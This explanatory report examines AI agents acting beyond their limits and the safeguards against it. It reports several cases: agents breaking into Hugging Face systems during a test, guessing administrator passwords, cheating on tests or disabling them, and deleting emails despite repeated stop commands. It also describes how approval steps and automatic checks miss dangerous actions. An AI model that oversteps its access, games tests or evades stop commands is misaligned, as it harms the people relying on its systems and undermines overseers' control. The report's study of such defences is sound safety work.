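Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 of the agents' actions. According to its timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the tests. They also read technical records of search queries. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets, but the company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators.

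The agents also affected other organisations. OpenAI (2026) found that they had used four accounts on four other services, relaying traffic through one, storing data in another and only reading data from the other two. OpenAI has found no sign of wider harm to those services.

The damage stayed small mainly because the agents were looking for information about a test. With the same access and a different goal, they could presumably have deleted or altered data that many other companies rely on. Their activity had also dropped by 12 July, partly because many runs had ended and partly because the agents had found little that helped them.

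### What carries over to deployed products

An ordinary customer is unlikely to cause an attack like this by accident. An internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of it, and some agents could reason for much longer than OpenAI's customers can pay for. The publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, and it too ran with reduced safeguards.

After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. The models' tendency to compromise other systems fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. OpenAI also reports that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked, and that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These preliminary results come from the company responsible, which already knew what to look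 for, so they probably overstate how well the same safeguards would handle something unfamiliar. And if people ran the agents a hundred times as often, a hundredfold reduction in the rate would leave the total number of compromises unchanged.

Some of the causes also occur outside hacking tests. In May, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet to complete, but the agent could not open the documents it linked to. The agent tried to break into an internal service to get internet access. Dead links are common in offices, and so are wrong credentials like the one that started the trouble at PocketOS. More reasoning effort also seems to raise the risk. Bouke reads OpenAI's chart as showing that almost no agents used the unapproved channel at the three lowest effort settings, compared with about 7% at the highest.

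### The environment's share

Bouke also audited 22 published incidents from January 2025 to September 2026 in which agents acted, or tried to act, beyond their limits. In 20 of them, the environment let the agent affect something outside its permitted scope. The other two were experiments whose design kept every effect inside the test environment. In 19 of the 22, the agent could reach the internet from an environment its operators had meant to isolate.

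Companies usually write such reports after something has gone wrong, so the 20 out of 22 is not an estimate of *b*. But the audit suggests that tighter boundaries could have prevented many of these effects, whatever the model tried.

Only one of the 22 incidents, a database deletion in July 2025, involved a deployed product. The rest came from tests and training. Bouke required a first-hand report from a developer, an evaluator or a public body, so a case like PocketOS, which the victim made public, would not normally qualify.

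According to thirteen reports, the agent carried on instead of stopping or asking for help. Five reports don't mention the subject. Google's Gemini stopped in all three of its intrusions once it recognised that the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a set-up mistake had disabled the command for doing so. If the log had recorded only the final outcome, it would have looked as if the agent had refused to stop.

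To measure *a* and *b* separately, researchers have to record blocked attempts as well as successful ones. Bouke found that only 11 of 102 agent safety evaluations clearly did so. In one study, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%, about half of the runs with an attempt. In another, a model made an attempt in 23 of 25 runs (92%) and succeeded in three (12%), about one in eight of the runs with an attempt. The second model tried more often, but it could seem much safer to someone who saw only the successes.

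## What limits the damage

Most companies can't change how often a model attempts something it shouldn't, but they can limit the damage by restricting an agent before it starts, requiring consent for its actions, stopping it partway, or undoing what it did.

### Limits set in advance

The simplest safeguard is to withhold any access the task doesn't need. This makes failures less severe because a wrong request is denied and changes nothing. Wang and colleagues apply this to the agent that bought eggs for $31 when its user only wanted to find cheap ones. If the agent had been able to report but not buy, it would have returned a list.

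The main drawback of restricting an agent's access is the set-up work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes, which isolate an agent's tools from the rest of the computer, as safe but laborious. Each new capability has to be configured, and a task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Narrow permissions also fail if the agent inherits a person's broader access, as happened when Amazon's Kiro inherited an engineer's.

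Writing "never delete anything" in an agent's instructions is a weaker safeguard than enforcing permissions in software, which checks each request and refuses forbidden ones whatever text the model has produced. The model generates its next action from the written prohibition together with the task, the error messages and everything else in the prompt. It may give the prohibition too little weight or read it too literally, as PocketOS's agent may have done with its rule about Git commands.

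*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested agents on programming tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Every prompt told the agents not to modify the tests. On short tasks, GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time under looser prompts and 1% under the strictest, which also told it to stop and explain any faulty test. On larger tasks from real software projects, a similar change of wording reduced its cheating only from 66% to 54%.

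Making the test files read-only prevented edits under every prompt, without harming the agents' normal work. But agents could still cheat in other ways, such as writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the agents did worse on ordinary tasks. Companies therefore have good reason to use both permissions and prompts, since a permission completely blocks one way of cheating and a prompt makes several less likely.

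Keeping an agent in a test system, separate from the live one, confines its mistakes to data nobody needs. The company has to maintain a second system, and the separation fails if the agent can find credentials for the live one. The test system may also be too small or too tidy to reveal a problem that would occur in the live one.

Caps limit how much an agent can do before someone checks its work. In the first section's example, an agent deleted 3,000 supposed duplicates overnight and was wrong about 2% of them. With a cap of 100 deletions a day, it would make about two wrong deletions before an employee could check, but the job would take a month. The cap only helps if the employee does check. A spending cap doesn't prevent wrong purchases below the limit, so a $50 cap would have allowed the egg purchase.

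A company can also cap the number of attempts an agent makes. For example, an agent might have a 0.1% chance per attempt of causing an effect outside its permitted scope and a 1% chance per attempt of giving up. By Bouke's formula, a company that accepts a 5% risk of such an effect can allow this agent 72 attempts, or 51 if the agent never gives up.

### Asking a person first

An approval step lets a person refuse an action before it does harm. It takes time and attention, and it fails when people stop reading what they approve.

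Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. To find out whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

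The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result because it sells the automatic check it compared them with. But the result is consistent with *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), in which software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

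According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start without any prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weak review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had enabled automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

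More prompts can therefore make people less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500, and argues that routine requests use up the attention a person should give to a dangerous one. If only irreversible actions required approval, and they made up 0.8% of all actions as in Anthropic's earlier sample, a person would see eight prompts per 1,000 actions. But the software would probably have failed to flag some irreversible actions, such as running the comparison tool that emptied a developer's live database.

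People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests, though many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger.

In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic check the default for most individual and team subscribers. A second model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which could bias the second model's judgement. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment.

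The check did slightly worse in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, missing 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

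### A stop that works

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent built on the open-source framework OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more text. Yue said her instruction disappeared in the process.

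The agent began removing emails in bulk. A screenshot on Willison's blog (2026) shows Yue asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands. She ran to the computer hosting it and ended the processes there. By then it had removed more than 200 emails.

Wang and colleagues call these deletions irreversible, which may be too strong. The commands in the screenshot refer to moving emails to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days.

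OpenClaw did have a stop command, but Yue never sent it on its own. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026) quotes a reply telling her that the word "stop" would have aborted the task. Shortly afterwards, OpenClaw (2026) added more stop phrases in several languages, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". The phrase must be the entire message, so "Stop don't do anything" may still not work.

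An emergency stop that works only when the owner types a set phrase is unreliable, because people in a panic don't look up the right wording. A more dependable design would let the owner use any device to end the process and revoke the agent's access, without going through the conversation. However, an agent stopped halfway through moving records between two systems may leave some records in both and others in neither.

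Even a stop control that works perfectly is useless if the harm takes nine seconds, as it did at PocketOS. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already set in motion. Wang and colleagues describe an Australian telecoms company whose bot kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and ending the program would not have brought back the technicians already on the road.

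Yue's task didn't require permission to delete anything. With read-only access to her inbox, the agent could still have made its suggestions, and losing her instruction would have done no harm.

### Giving the agent a way to give up

An agent may also stop on its own if it has an acceptable way to do so. Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a faulty task for a person, which ended the run. On the larger software tasks, this option cut cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The prompt had already told the agents to stop if a test was faulty, so having a specific way to stop seems to have mattered.

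Those models date from 2025. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on nine programming problems with faulty tests. Each figure below is based on 360 runs.

| What the agents received | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| No extra measure | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction not to cheat | 16.9% |
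| A tool for reporting faults | 15.0% |
| A written policy against cheating | 9.7% |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% |

Combining the tool and the policy had no detectable effect on cost or on how many problems the agents solved. All the remaining cheating came from two Gemini models, one of which cheated more often with only the tool or only the policy than with neither. Gomez left out models that rarely cheated to begin with, so the first figure overstates how often a typical model would cheat on these problems.

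In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied obstacles more like the wrong credential at PocketOS. They gave coding agents tasks that only outside help could unblock, such as a repair in a folder the agent had no permission to change. In 98.6% of these runs the agent gathered enough evidence to tell that it was stuck, yet about a third of the runs continued to the 80-step limit. Some agents guessed administrator passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Giving the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person reduced the share of runs that reached the limit from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with unsafe requests from 3.89% to 0.68%.

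The tool led to a few unnecessary handovers, and one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used it. In 35.7% of the handover reports, the agent only partly described what it had done and checked, so the person taking over might have to repeat some of the work.

An agent also has to recognise that something is wrong. *AgentAbstain* (2026) found that models respond reliably to explicit signals, such as error messages, but miss implicit ones, such as a request that would reach far more people than it should. An option to give up would probably not have saved the photographer's drive, because the agent that erased it had met no obstacle.

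### Undoing the damage

A delay before deletion, like the 48 hours at Railway, helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Suppose the company whose agent deleted 3,000 records overnight has an employee check 50 random deletions a day. If 2% of the deletions are wrong, she has an 87% chance of finding a wrong one within 48 hours and a 99.9% chance within a week. Extending the delay to a week may therefore be worth the extra storage.

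Delaying permanent deletion also keeps data that the company may have a legal duty to erase, so the delay can't be unlimited. It gives no protection if the agent can use a route that skips it, as PocketOS's agent did at Railway, or can empty the recycle bin itself.

Backups can restore data after wrong edits as well as deletions. They don't include anything that changed after the last copy, and they protect against an agent only if the agent can't access them. They can also fail without anyone noticing. One of the backups in Wu's personal assistant had been broken for 60 days before Wu noticed.

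Some effects can't be undone by technical means. A company can correct a false answer by writing to everyone who received it, but only if it recorded who they were. Compensation moves the loss from the victim to the company, which gives the company a reason to prevent further losses. But it can't undo a patient's missed operation, and it rarely reaches people who don't know they have a claim. The airline in the earlier example would have to contact most of its misled customers itself to compensate them.

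### Why each safeguard leaves gaps

Wang and colleagues argue that four common sources of reassurance each leave gaps. One is lower autonomy, which they say changes how systems fail but doesn't rule out failure, since all twelve of their failure modes occur at both levels of autonomy. Another is the approval step, which may be missing when it is needed. At one financial firm, a deceptive request led an agent to export 45,000 customer records without requiring anyone's approval.

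They also doubt that testing a model is enough, because many incidents involve no attacker or harmful request. One user asked Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, to tidy a desktop and lost a folder with about 15 years of family photographs. A good track record can also lead people to watch less closely and leave old permissions in place. Yue said weeks of success with the test inbox had made her overconfident.

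Wang and colleagues argue only against relying on any single safeguard, and their case is convincing. It doesn't show how much each safeguard helps, because a collection of failures leaves out those that a safeguard prevented. The option to stop in *ImpossibleBench* also didn't prevent every failure, but it removed five-sixths of GPT-5's cheating. The point about autonomy seems the weakest of the four, because a failure mode can occur at both levels of autonomy and do far less damage at one of them, as with an agent that can list eggs but not buy them.

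Imperfect safeguards can work well together if they fail for different reasons. Suppose an agent attempts a wrong deletion once in 1,000 tasks, permissions block 90% of those attempts, an automatic check misses 17% of the rest, and the backup fails one time in 20. If the failures are independent, a permanent loss occurs about once in 1.2 million tasks. If the agent's credentials also let it delete the backups, a permanent loss could occur about once in 59,000 tasks.

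### Which measures have evidence from real use

The automatic check has the most direct evidence from real use. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users had chosen their own setting, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of work they did in each.

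Agents also pause on their own in real use. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 12% of its pauses were to request missing credentials or access, as PocketOS's agent should have done. These figures don't measure how much harm the pauses prevented. The large reductions from reporting tools and the results for read-only files come from benchmarks.

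The evidence for separate test systems, delayed deletion and backups comes from individual incidents. Dropbox's old versions restored Baude's lecture notes, and Railway's off-site copies restored PocketOS's data. These cases show that recovery can work, but not how often. The case for spending caps, emergency stops outside the conversation and automatic compensation is based mainly on design reasoning.

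This weakness matters less for some of these measures, because a company can test them itself. It can restore a backup onto a spare machine, or press the stop button during a harmless task and time how long the agent keeps going.
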